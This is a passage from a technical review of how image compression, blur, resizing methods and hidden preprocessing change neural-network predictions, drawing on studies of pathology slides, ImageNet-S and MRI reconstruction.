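Most of these flips were in borderline cases, which were common for these classifiers. Before any reconstruction, the classifiers were right about only 73 per cent of masses and 56 per cent of calcium deposits. A stronger classifier would probably flip less often. But correcting the result for one X-ray does not help a different patient whose result changes from malignant to benign.

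## Compressed and out-of-focus pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue stained with dyes and mounted on glass slides. Many laboratories now scan these slides so that people and neural networks can analyze the images. The scans are far larger than X-rays. According to Høibø, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images*, one scan can measure 200,000 by 100,000 pixels, or 20 billion in total, and take up more than 55 gigabytes uncompressed.

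An ordinary classifier cannot process an image this large at once, so software cuts it into patches a few hundred pixels across and runs the classifier on each one. Another step may combine the results into a single prediction for the slide.

### An original that is already compressed

Most commercial scanners save slides as JPEG or JPEG 2000, as Lee, Seong and colleagues (2025) note in *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology*. JPEG typically makes the file about ten times smaller. The "original" slides in most studies have therefore already lost some information, and an "uncompressed" test image has usually been compressed once, by the scanner.

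Hospitals often compress slides a second time when they convert them from a scanner's own format to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) took slides that the scanner had saved at JPEG quality 80 and converted them with two converters, one that recompressed them at quality 80 and one at 90. A pathologist and several scientists saw no difference between the versions. The team tested tumour classifiers in 64 combinations of dataset, resolution and network, training each 50 times on different splits of the data.

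Conversion made no statistically significant difference in 59 combinations. It did in the other five, sometimes improving performance. In the worst case, a classifier for bladder cancer lost about 4 per cent in accuracy and 0.07 in AUROC. That classifier used reduced-resolution copies of the slides, which the converters seem to produce differently, so recompression may not explain the whole loss.

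### A stress test with twelve kinds of damage

In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (2021), Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues tested a convolutional network that detects prostate cancer. The network sorts patches of 300 by 300 pixels, about 0.15 millimetres across, into tumour, benign gland and other benign tissue. It had been more than 98 per cent accurate on slides from outside its training data.

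The team assembled six test sets from four institutions and several scanner models. Each contained 50,000 patches of tumour, 50,000 of benign gland and 20,000 of other benign tissue, all of which the network initially classified correctly. One set came from the network's own training images and served as a control. As expected, the network performed best on that set.

The team then altered every patch in 12 ways. They blurred, stretched and compressed it, and changed its brightness, contrast or staining. They pasted on dark spots, threads, greasy fingerprints and stray skin-like cells, all of which occur on real slides. They also rotated and mirrored the patches, which doesn't damage the tissue.

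They measured the effect with the F1 score for tumours:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of tumour patches the network still detects, *FN* the number it misses and *FP* the number of benign patches it labels as tumour. Because the team kept only correctly classified patches, the score starts at 1.0 and can only fall. It measures the network's consistency with its earlier output and excludes flips that correct a mistake, which would have been few because the network made few mistakes to begin with.

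The compression tests started from JPEG quality 80, a common scanner setting. F1 began to fall at quality 75 but stayed above 0.95 down to quality 15, below which it dropped suddenly. Compression caused roughly as many missed tumours as false alarms. If the numbers are equal, an F1 of 0.95 means the classifier misses 2,500 of 50,000 tumour patches and raises 2,500 false alarms. A hospital may find that unacceptable, and Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues advise against any quality below 80.

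For comparison, a thread across the patch reduced F1 to as low as 0.92. Even rotating a patch reduced it to as low as 0.976, so some patches were close enough to the decision boundary that almost any change could flip their classification.

The choice of patients also affected the results. Three of the test sets were scans of the same 51 patients on different scanners. Under several kinds of damage, the network produced up to four times as many false alarms on these sets as on two of the others. Their benign patches came from tissue beside tumours, which often contains precancerous changes. Before any alteration, the network gave these patches an average tumour probability of 3 to 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in one of the other sets. The same network will look more fragile when tested on a set with many borderline patches.

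### Blur that pathologists still accept

A scanner can focus well on one part of a slide and badly on another because the tissue is not perfectly flat. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues simulated this with 16 levels of Gaussian blur. Pathologists found the two mildest levels tolerable, but the network missed 372 of the 50,000 tumour patches (0.7 per cent) at the first and 2,476 (5 per cent) at the second. The F1 score can look reassuring despite these misses. At the second level, it would still be about 0.975 if the network raised no false alarms.

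The paper describes the first level as a blur kernel one pixel wide. Such a kernel leaves an image unchanged, so the number probably refers to the blur's radius or a similar setting. This ambiguity makes the levels hard to match with those in other studies.

Blur mostly made the network miss tumours, whereas it mostly caused false alarms in the wrist-fracture classifier. The missed patches tended to contain very little tumour, or tumour that closely resembles healthy glands. Maps of the image areas that influenced the network highlighted roughly the same areas before and after blur changed its prediction, so blur had apparently weakened the evidence in those areas.

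The network can miss a patch and still detect the cancer, because a large tumour fills many patches and the network needs to find only some of them. The danger is greater for a tumour that covers only a few glands, and blur tends to flip patches containing such small tumours. The team did not count how many patients' diagnoses would change. *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality* (2019), a Google Research study, reached similar conclusions about blur with a detector of breast-cancer metastases, tumours that have spread from the original site.

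Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025), in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction*, looked for a way to improve predictions on blurred slides. The main task was to tell low-grade from high-grade breast cancer on slides from 916 patients. Training on blurred patches made networks better on blurred slides but worse on sharp ones. On sharp slides, a simple convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.887 when trained on sharp patches, but 0.776 when trained on patches with a blur width of 1 pixel.

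They therefore trained several versions of each classifier at different levels of blur and sent each patch to the version that suited its sharpness. To measure sharpness, the program compares every pixel with its neighbours and calculates how much the differences vary across the patch. A blurred patch has few abrupt changes, so the differences vary little. The slide's final score is an average of the versions' predictions, weighted by the number of patches each one received.

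The table gives the AUROC for two classifiers. One uses a convolutional network, and the other uses UNI, a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of slides.

| Blur added to the slides | Convolutional, one version | Convolutional, several versions | UNI, one version | UNI, several versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, every patch | 0.702 | 0.868 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| Mixed levels | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.931 | 0.944 |

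When every patch was heavily blurred, the single UNI version fell to 0.577, not far above guessing, while the combination reached 0.879. Blur this heavy makes most of the cell structure unrecognisable, so coarse patterns must contain a good deal of information about the grade.

A few sharp areas can also keep a slide usable. The single UNI version scored 0.861 when 80 per cent of the patches were heavily blurred, 10 per cent moderately, and 10 per cent slightly or not at all. This version learns how much weight to give each patch, so it can give more weight to the clearest ones.

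Xiang and colleagues chose the sharpness thresholds using the same validation patients on whom they reported results, so the gains may be slightly overstated. In the 100 patients with the blurriest real slides, the combination predicted grade and two tumour markers better than a single version did, but a third marker slightly worse. In the 200 patients with the blurriest slides, it did about as well or better on every task.

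### Nuclei, metastases and immune cells

Many pathology networks outline structures by giving every pixel a class (segmentation) or locate objects (detection), rather than classifying whole images. Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020) studied three such tasks in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*. They trained a separate AlexNet for each task on high-quality images, then compressed only the test images.

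The table shows how far JPEG 2000 could shrink the files before the scores dropped steeply. It also gives the smallest file size at which a pathologist felt comfortable doing the same task.

| Task | Magnification | Score before | Score after, with file size | Pathologist's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining cell nuclei | 10× | F1 0.83 | 0.80 at 3% | 3% |
| Outlining metastases in lymph nodes | 5× | AUROC 0.81 | 0.79 at 4% | 1% |
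| Finding lymphocytes, a type of immune cell | 20× | F1 0.896 | 0.89 at 5% | 7% |

Only one pathologist judged each task, from ten images per level, and gave an opinion rather than a diagnosis that the team could check.

The percentages overstate how much storage a hospital would save. Lossless compression reduced the files to between 33 and 53 per cent of their original size, so the original size is evidently that of the raw pixels. A scanner's JPEG file is already about a tenth of that size. Compressing to 5 per cent of the raw size would therefore roughly halve the size of the files a hospital stores.

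Chen and colleagues suggest that methods based on large structures tolerate more compression than those based on fine texture. They found that heavy compression affected metastasis outlining least, perhaps because the network worked at low magnification, where individual cells matter less. Among the features of nuclei they measured, those that describe small areas of tissue were generally the least stable, and those that describe the layout of nuclei across the whole image were the most stable.

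Chen and colleagues also compare their networks with an older prostate-cancer program by Doyle and colleagues, which relied on the size and position of the openings inside glands. The older program tolerated a 99.6 per cent reduction in file size, against less than 97 per cent for the neural networks. Its files could therefore be 250 times smaller than the originals, compared with about 33 times for the networks, although Chen and colleagues call the difference marginal.

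The explanation is plausible, since JPEG 2000 discards fine detail first, but the results from the three tasks are weak evidence for it. When images were compressed to 4 to 5 per cent of their original size, the lymphocyte detector's score fell by less than 1 per cent and the metastasis network's by about 2 per cent, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Metastasis outlining looks most robust only under extreme compression, where its score fell by 0.4 and the lymphocyte score by about 0.7. Those two falls aren't directly comparable, because the lymphocyte score is an F1 score, which can fall to zero, while the metastasis score is an AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

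Low magnification could also help because shrinking a compressed 40× scan to 5× averages 64 pixels into one, which cancels much of the compression error. Testing one task at several magnifications, and comparing compression before shrinking with compression after it, would separate these effects.

Adding compressed images to the training set raised F1 by 0.01 when the test images had a PSNR of 30 to 40 dB, and by 0.05 to 0.09 when they had a PSNR of 21 to 27 dB. Below 21 dB, the gain was at most 0.04, presumably because too little detail remained to learn from.

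### Lung-cancer slides under JPEG 2000

In August 2026, Ji, Yook and colleagues published a newer test of compression, *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*. They used 86 slides of lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, on which four pathologists had outlined the tumours. They trained four networks to reproduce the outlines on patches of 512 by 512 pixels at 20× magnification. Three were versions of U-Net, a convolutional network, built on MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The fourth, SegFormer, is a vision transformer.

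All four networks were trained only on losslessly stored patches. The team then compressed the test patches at ten rates, where a rate of 10 means a target size of one tenth of the raw size. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the pathologists', divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Rate | PSNR | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | SegFormer |
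|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lossless) | infinite | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 39.8 dB | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 33.5 dB | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| 15 | 30.6 dB | 0.800 | 0.735 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| 20 | 28.7 dB | 0.790 | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| 25 | 27.4 dB | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 |
| 30 | 26.5 dB | 0.780 | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.668 |
| 40 | 25.1 dB | 0.770 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.604 |
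| 60 | 23.6 dB | 0.768 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| 80 | 22.6 dB | 0.749 | 0.591 | 0.546 | 0.546 |

The raw test patches took up 66.0 gigabytes. Lossless JPEG 2000 reduced this to 36.0 gigabytes (a saving of 45 per cent), a compression rate of 10 to 6.8 (90 per cent), a rate of 15 to 4.5 (93 per cent), a rate of 25 to 2.8 (96 per cent) and a rate of 80 to 1.1 (98 per cent). Most of the saving is achieved by a rate of 10, at which the networks' scores had fallen by between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. Ji and colleagues recommend rates of 5 to 10. Like Chen and colleagues' figures, these savings are relative to raw pixels, and the scanner's own files were probably already compressed.

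The team concludes that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers, but it tested only one transformer, SegFormer, which is too few to judge the whole family. SegFormer did decline earliest, losing 10 per cent of its score at a rate of 20, while the other networks lost 4 to 6 per cent. But at a rate of 80, ResNet-50 had dropped to the same score as SegFormer, having lost 29 per cent compared with SegFormer's 34. MobileNetV3 was the outlier, and the two ResNets were closer to SegFormer than to MobileNetV3. The team's explanation, that transformers lack a built-in focus on local patterns, doesn't account for ResNet-50's decline.

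ResNet-50 and SegFormer may also be failing almost completely at the highest rates, where their scores match. In the slide region that the paper shows, SegFormer found almost no tumour at a rate of 80, yet its average Dice score was still 0.546. The average may be this high because a patch without tumour gets a perfect score when the network marks nothing. If about half the patches had no tumour, a network that never marked any would score around 0.5.

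SegFormer's confidence fell well before its predictions changed. In an example in the paper, it dropped from 0.95 without compression to 0.68 at a compression rate of 20, and fell below the 0.5 threshold at a rate of 40. MobileNetV3 stayed above 0.7 up to a rate of 60. A laboratory that monitors confidence as well as predictions could notice such a decline before errors appear.

### Compressors that learn

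A neural network called an *autoencoder* can also compress images. Its encoder turns an image into a small set of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Developers usually judge such compressors by file size and by how similar the rebuilt image is to the original, as both Lee and colleagues and Høibø and colleagues did. Høibø and colleagues' best models made patches 34 to 40 per cent smaller than JPEG at quality 90, but the team did not test whether a classifier still gave the same answers.

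In *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025) took three autoencoders from image generators and retrained their decoders on pathology slides, rewarding them when the pathology model UNI gave the rebuilt patch nearly the same embedding as the original. DC-AE, which compresses the most, stores a 256-by-256-pixel patch in 8 kilobytes, or in 2 after a rounding step that barely changes the result. JPEG needs 18 kilobytes at quality 75 and 5 at quality 10.

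In one test, a classifier sorted patches of colorectal tissue into nine classes. Its accuracy was 96.3 per cent on the originals and 89.2 per cent on DC-AE's versions, but retraining DC-AE raised the latter to 94.7 per cent. With SD-3, an autoencoder that compresses less, accuracy was 96.4 per cent, about the same as on the originals. In a second test, which involved distinguishing two types of breast cancer, accuracy fell from 94.9 to 93.3 per cent with the retrained DC-AE. This drop was smaller than the typical variation between parts of the data.

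The team compared the autoencoders with JPEG only on segmentation. The Dice score for regions of breast tissue was 71.6 per cent on the originals, 71.2 with JPEG at quality 50, and 60.6 with JPEG at quality 10. The retrained DC-AE also scored 71.2, with a smaller file than either JPEG setting. Its PSNR was only 21 dB, compared with 25 dB for JPEG at quality 10, so PSNR was as poor a guide here as it was for the wrist X-rays.

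The breast results may overstate the method's performance. The retraining used breast slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and both breast tests drew on the same archive, so the decoder may have trained on some of the test slides. The colorectal result is probably a better measure. Learned decoders also carry a specific risk, which is that they may redraw a cell incorrectly but leave it looking normal, whereas heavy JPEG compression leaves visible blocks that a pathologist can recognize as damage. Before retraining, DC-AE changed the contents and structure of some cells.

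### Why the tolerated levels disagree

The table sets out the strongest compression that each study found to do little harm.

| Study | Task | Starting point | Little loss down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues | Classifying prostate patches | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 15 (F1 above 0.95) |
| Chen and colleagues | Nuclei, metastases, lymphocytes | High-quality scanner images | JPEG 2000 at 3 to 5% of raw size |
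| Ji and colleagues | Outlining lung tumours | Lossless copies of scanner images | JPEG 2000 at 10% of raw size |
| Yellapragada and colleagues | Outlining breast tissue | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 (10 was far too low) |

The compression ratio produced by a JPEG quality setting depends on the image, and the same ratio can damage different images by different amounts. Compressing files to a tenth of their size gave a PSNR of about 40 dB for Chen and colleagues' images but 33.5 dB for Ji and colleagues'. One reason is probably that the slides contained different amounts of empty glass, which compresses more easily than tissue, as the black areas of a mammogram do. Høibø and colleagues found that removing the glass-only parts of JPEG slides reduced file size by 6 to 62 per cent.

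The studies also mean different things by "little loss". In Ji and colleagues' data, if a laboratory accepts a 5 per cent drop in the Dice score, the highest tested compression rate that stays within this limit is 20 for MobileNetV3, 15 for the two ResNets and 10 for SegFormer. If it accepts only a 1 per cent drop, the highest rate is 5 for all four models.

Before lowering a scanner's quality setting, a laboratory needs to count how often the change flips its own classifier's predictions on its own slides. To learn whether those flips cause missed cancers, it also needs a labelled sample with many small and borderline tumours.

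## Decoding, resizing and hidden earlier processing

Two programs can open the same image file, shrink it to the same size and still give a network different pixel values. This may have happened to the bladder-cancer classifier that lost accuracy after a change of file format. Researchers often describe loading and resizing in a single phrase, although the choices involved can lower a classifier's accuracy by several percentage points.

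### How software shrinks an image

Each pixel of the small image corresponds to a position in the large one. If *N* pixels along one side become *n*, the centre of output pixel *i*, counting from 0, lies at

*x* = (*i* + ½)*N*/*n* − ½

in the large image. Shrinking 100 by 100 pixels to 5 by 5 gives the positions 9.5, 29.5, 49.5, 69.5 and 89.5 along each side, all halfway between two source pixels. The program then has to work out a value for each position. Four methods are common:

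- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest source pixel.
- Bilinear resizing averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight.
- Bicubic resizing uses 16 pixels, some with small negative weights, which keeps edges sharper.
- Area resizing averages every source pixel that the output pixel covers.

Bilinear and bicubic resizing work well for enlarging an image, but when they shrink one by a factor of 20, they skip most of its pixels. Anti-aliased versions avoid this by averaging over a region that widens in proportion to the shrinkage.

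Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, showed the effect of anti-aliasing by lighting one pixel at a time in a 100-by-100 image and shrinking it to 5 by 5. Without anti-aliasing, only four source pixels affected the chosen output pixel, each contributing a quarter of its brightness. With anti-aliasing, pixels across a wide area each contributed a little. The table applies the same arithmetic to a faulty pixel at a random position that reads 200 grey levels too high.

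| Method | Source pixels per output pixel | Chance that the fault has any effect | Largest error in an output pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 in 400 | 200 levels |
| Bilinear | 4 | 1 in 100 | 50 levels |
| Bicubic (common weights) | 16 | 1 in 25 | about 63 levels |
| Area | 400 | certain | 0.5 levels |
| Anti-aliased bilinear | up to 1,600 | certain | about 0.5 levels |

Averaged over all positions of the fault, every method adds a total error of half a grey level to the small image. Area resizing always passes on 1/400 of the fault, while nearest-neighbour resizing usually drops it and occasionally keeps it at full strength. A defective pixel stays in the same place on the detector, so a pipeline that shrinks whole frames by nearest-neighbour resizing will either lose the fault in every image or keep it in all of them.

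A dead column is more serious. Nearest-neighbour resizing reads only five of the 100 columns, so it misses the dead one 95 per cent of the time, but when it does read it, a fifth of the small image is blank. Area resizing averages all the columns, so the dead one darkens one column of the small image by 5 per cent. Bad pixels still need masking before they are averaged, because a pixel stuck at 65,000 in a 16-bit astronomical image raises the average of its block by about 160 units, which can be more than a faint galaxy adds.

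The methods also leave different amounts of noise. If each source pixel has independent noise of 10 levels, the small image has noise of 10 levels with nearest-neighbour resizing, 5 with bilinear and 0.5 with area. For a network trained on area-resized images, nearest-neighbour images would be noisier than the training data even if every detector pixel worked.

### How fine detail becomes a false pattern

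Reading too few pixels can also create patterns that were never in the scene, an effect called *aliasing*. Suppose an image has vertical stripes, alternating three dark columns with three light ones, and a program keeps every fifth column. It reads columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, which are dark, light, light, light, dark and dark. The small image also has stripes three pixels wide, but each pixel stands for five original columns, so the stripes look five times as wide as they really are.

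Averaging each group of five columns weakens the false pattern, but the averages still alternate between 40 and 60 per cent of full brightness. Anti-aliased bilinear resizing, which averages over a wider region, narrows the range to 48 to 52 per cent. A classifier that relies on texture could mistake the strong false stripes for a real feature, such as coarse tissue fibres, but would probably ignore the faint ones.

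### What common libraries do by default

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu compared the resizing functions of several popular libraries in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021). When they shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of eight, the Python library Pillow produced a smooth outline, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with their default settings at the time, produced a broken one, much like nearest-neighbour resizing does.

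Parmar and colleagues studied scores for image generators. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the mean and spread of a classification network's internal features for real and generated images. The network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to resize other images first. When the team shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 pixels across to 299, the aliased versions had noisier hair and glasses, and the network's features differed depending on which library did the resizing. This is good evidence that resizing affects what a network computes. The team did not measure classification accuracy, so the study can't show how many predictions would change.

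Some of those defaults have since changed. The *Resize* function in PyTorch's torchvision package has applied anti-aliasing by default since version 0.17. Earlier versions applied it to images in Pillow's format but not to the same images stored as tensors (arrays of numbers). Pillow also once read a fixed number of source pixels, but its current filters use every source pixel that can contribute.

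Other libraries still differ. Anti-aliasing is off by default in TensorFlow and in keras3's *op_image_resize*. Shocher (2026) notes in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* that the bicubic and Lanczos options in OpenCV 5.0.0 read a fixed number of pixels, while its area option averages pixels. (Lanczos resizing resembles bicubic but uses more pixels.) A team that trains a network in PyTorch and runs it through OpenCV can therefore introduce aliasing even if it uses a resizing method with the same name in both.

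### ImageNet-S and the cost of a mismatch

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, measured how much such differences reduce accuracy. They built ImageNet-S, a set of versions of ImageNet prepared with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizing methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on the others. The table shows its percentage accuracy for each combination of training and test resizing.

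| Training method | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
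| OpenCV bicubic | 76.2 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method lost 1.2 percentage points when the test images were resized with OpenCV's bilinear method, although both are called bilinear. It lost 4.5 points with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. A network trained with that nearest-neighbour method and tested with Pillow's bilinear method lost only 1.3 points. One likely reason for the difference is that nearest-neighbour images contain aliasing, which a network learns to tolerate only if its training images contain it.

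When the training and test methods matched, accuracy was between 76.0 and 76.7 per cent for five of the six methods. Using the same method throughout therefore mattered more than which method it was. OpenCV bicubic reached only 74.8 per cent. Every value in its row is within 0.2 points of the corresponding value for Pillow bicubic, so the researchers may have trained that network on Pillow's images by mistake.

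These figures may underestimate the losses for scientific images. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 500 pixels wide, and the test shrinks its shorter side to 256 pixels, so even nearest-neighbour resizing uses a fair share of the original pixels. A radiograph or camera frame several thousand pixels across shrinks far more, which makes the results of different resizing methods differ more.

Decoders had a smaller effect. They differ because some libraries reverse JPEG's cosine transform with a faster approximation, which gives slightly different pixel values. A ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow had an accuracy of 76.4 per cent with either Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.3 per cent with FFmpeg. But in a separate test of 13 ready-made networks, the three decoders gave accuracies within 0.05 percentage points of one another. Wang and colleagues do not explain why FFmpeg made a difference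 only in the first test.

The paper describes the ready-made networks as trained with Pillow's decoder and bilinear resizing, yet all 13 did better with DALI, a decoder from the chip company NVIDIA, and with OpenCV's bilinear method than with Pillow's versions. A follow-up study, *SysNoise* (2023), lists the same accuracies for four of them but gives DALI as the training tool. Users of a downloaded network may likewise have an incorrect description of how its training images were prepared.

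*SysNoise* extends the test to 26 networks, four decoders and 11 resizing methods. Changing the resizing method lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at worst. The largest loss was 9.3 points, for MCUNet, a network small enough to run on a microcontroller with 320 kilobytes of memory. Larger networks of the same design generally lost less, so the choice of resizing software deserves the most attention when a small network runs on an instrument with little computing power.

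### Resizing twice, stretching and cropping

A classifier that works from an archive's preview images receives pictures that software has already shrunk at least once. Shocher tested the effect of repeated shrinking by reducing 50 photographs from 2,047 pixels across to 255, both directly and in five steps. With the Pillow library's Lanczos method, predictions for the two versions differed for 2 per cent of the photographs. For a ResNet-18, they differed for 17 per cent with Pillow's bilinear method and 21 per cent with OpenCV's area method. The highest rate was 44 per cent, for the small network MobileNetV3 with the scikit-image library's bicubic method.

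The photographs had no labels, so the experiment measures flips, not errors. It used only 50 scenes, so the percentages are rough. Shocher also added random noise to the directly shrunk images, matching the overall size of the change caused by the extra resizing steps. The noise often caused at least as many flips as those steps. Repeated resizing therefore seems to be harmful because the total change is large, with no sign that the pattern of the change is especially damaging.

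Shocher also built a resizing method from a camera's point spread function, so that shrinking an image imitates photographing the scene from further away. With this method, shrinking an image in five steps gave practically the same pixels as shrinking it in one, and no predicted labels changed. The tests used assumed camera properties rather than those of the cameras that took the photographs, and did not measure accuracy.

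Many networks require square input, so software also has to stretch rectangular images, crop them or add blank borders (letterboxing). *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares stretching and letterboxing for networks that measure a baby's head in ultrasound images from a handheld probe. With the same trained networks and images, the average error was 49.5 millimetres after stretching and 16.6 after letterboxing. Stretching squeezed the head along one axis, so the networks underestimated every measurement.

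This was a measurement task, in which a change of shape directly changes the answer. Letterboxing also left most of the problem unsolved. Even with the best preprocessing, the error was 6.9 times the error on the hospital's own images.

Stretching can be the better choice for other images. In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), a ResNet-18 identified 58.7 per cent of ancient cuneiform signs correctly when software resized each whole image to the required shape. Accuracy fell to 34.0 per cent when the training images were randomly cropped and mirrored and the test images were cropped at the centre. A crop can remove a stroke that distinguishes one sign from another, and a mirrored sign may look like a different one. Because the training changed as well as the test, this comparison shows the effect of an unsuitable method more than that of a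 mismatch between training and test processing.

### Why processed MRI data make algorithms look better

Images in public databases have usually been through several processing steps that the database may not document. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed how these steps can distort research on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They studied *image reconstruction*, which means computing an image from a scanner's measurements, and did not test classifiers.

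An MRI scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns in the image, a set of numbers known as k-space. The low frequencies at its centre describe broad shapes, and the high frequencies towards its edges describe fine detail. To save time, a scanner can measure only part of k-space, and an algorithm then estimates the rest. Researchers who develop these algorithms need complete raw measurements, which are scarce. Many therefore download finished images, convert them back into k-space, discard some of the values and test how well an algorithm recovers the image.

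This goes wrong if the scanner's software has enlarged the image by *zero-padding*, surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before computing the image. The measured values then occupy only the centre of the new k-space. Test procedures usually keep more values near the centre than near the edges, so they keep an unrealistically large share of the measured values. In one example, researchers would report keeping 17 per cent of the values, a sixfold reduction in scan time, but with the common twofold padding they would keep 38 per cent of the measured values, only a 2.6-fold reduction.

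Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways and used them to test three types of algorithm, including a neural network. Twofold padding made the test easier, which lowered the measured error by 26 to 42 per cent without any improvement in the algorithms.

JPEG compression had a similar effect for a different reason. It removes fine detail, which makes the image easier to reconstruct. The test then compares the reconstruction with the compressed image, so the missing detail does not count as an error. At JPEG quality 20, the measured error fell by 15 to 67 per cent, depending on the algorithm and the amount of data discarded. The paper's abstract gives the largest artificial improvement as 48 per cent, but its results table includes the 67 per cent figure. Even at the default quality of 75, the neural network's error on one example was 30 per cent lower, with no visible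 difference between the images.

The benefit disappears on real measurements. The neural network trained on padded data performed 47 per cent worse on unpadded data than on padded data.

### What carries over to classifiers

A classifier is scored against labels, so compressing the test images does not automatically improve its score. If compression removes a hairline fracture from an image labeled "fracture" and the classifier misses it, the test counts an error. But if the people who wrote the labels saw only the compressed images, they may have missed the fracture too, and the test would then count the wrong answer "healthy" as correct.

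Counting flipped predictions can miss the effects of earlier processing, a problem similar to the one in MRI. If software has already compressed an archive's files, as it does in most slide scanners, the count covers only the effect of further processing. The total effect of all processing since the detector recorded the image could be much larger.

Processing can also make a test's results harder to interpret. *Déjà VAE* (2026) examines detectors that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs. In the original test set, the two groups differed in size and shape, so a detector could use those differences to tell them apart. To remove the differences, the researchers cropped and resized the generated pictures to match the real ones and saved them as JPEGs of quality 75. All the detectors then found fewer of the generated pictures.

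A control test that added only one extra resize and JPEG save accounted for most of every detector's decline, so the decline might not mean that the detectors had relied on the shortcut. Such detectors depend on faint traces in the pixels, so they are probably more sensitive to resaving than a classifier of galaxies or tumours. The same kind of control would be useful whenever researchers resize one group of images to match another.

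### Keeping preprocessing the same

The most direct remedy is to prepare images with the same code for training and later use. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) does this with a shared function that runs before every call to the network. The paper did not test separate code for comparison, but the ImageNet-S results support the approach, since matching the methods used in training and testing gave the best or nearly the best accuracy in most cases.

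Two pipelines that share a preprocessing function may still produce different pixels. In *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, a PyTorch user reports that a ResNet-50's official preprocessing gave different pixels for the same photograph depending on whether it was supplied as a Pillow image or first converted to an array. A team should therefore also use the same library version and input format in both pipelines. It can check the result by running a few dozen images through both and subtracting the final arrays.

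Anti-aliased resizing limits the effect of single faulty pixels and false patterns, but adding it to an already trained network can lower accuracy. In Lohn's test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it reduced Inception V3's accuracy from 86.9 to 85.0 per cent and VGG16's from 71.3 to 69.0 per cent. Lohn attributes the loss to blurring. A mismatch with the training images could also explain it, because in ImageNet-S, networks trained on Pillow's anti-aliased images did about as well as the others. Retraining both networks with anti-aliasing would distinguish between the two explanations.

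### Anti-aliasing inside the network

Aliasing can also arise within a network, because many layers shrink their grids by keeping only every second value in each direction. Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, added fixed blur filters to ResNet-50 at the points where this happens. The filters add no trainable weights.

The effect of the blur filters on accuracy depended heavily on where they were placed. Blurring the skip connections, shortcuts that carry values past several layers, raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.5 to as much as 77.2 per cent. Where these shortcuts shrink the grid, they process one position at a time, so they cannot learn to average neighbouring values themselves. Blurring after every convolutional layer lowered accuracy to between 68.0 and 73.9 per cent, depending on the filter's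 width, presumably because it removed useful detail.

The best version combined blur filters, smoother activation functions and stronger augmentation. It reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and improved on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The team did not test different image-resizing tools. The filters cannot undo aliasing that occurs before the image reaches the network, so careful resizing is still necessary.

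### Training on several methods

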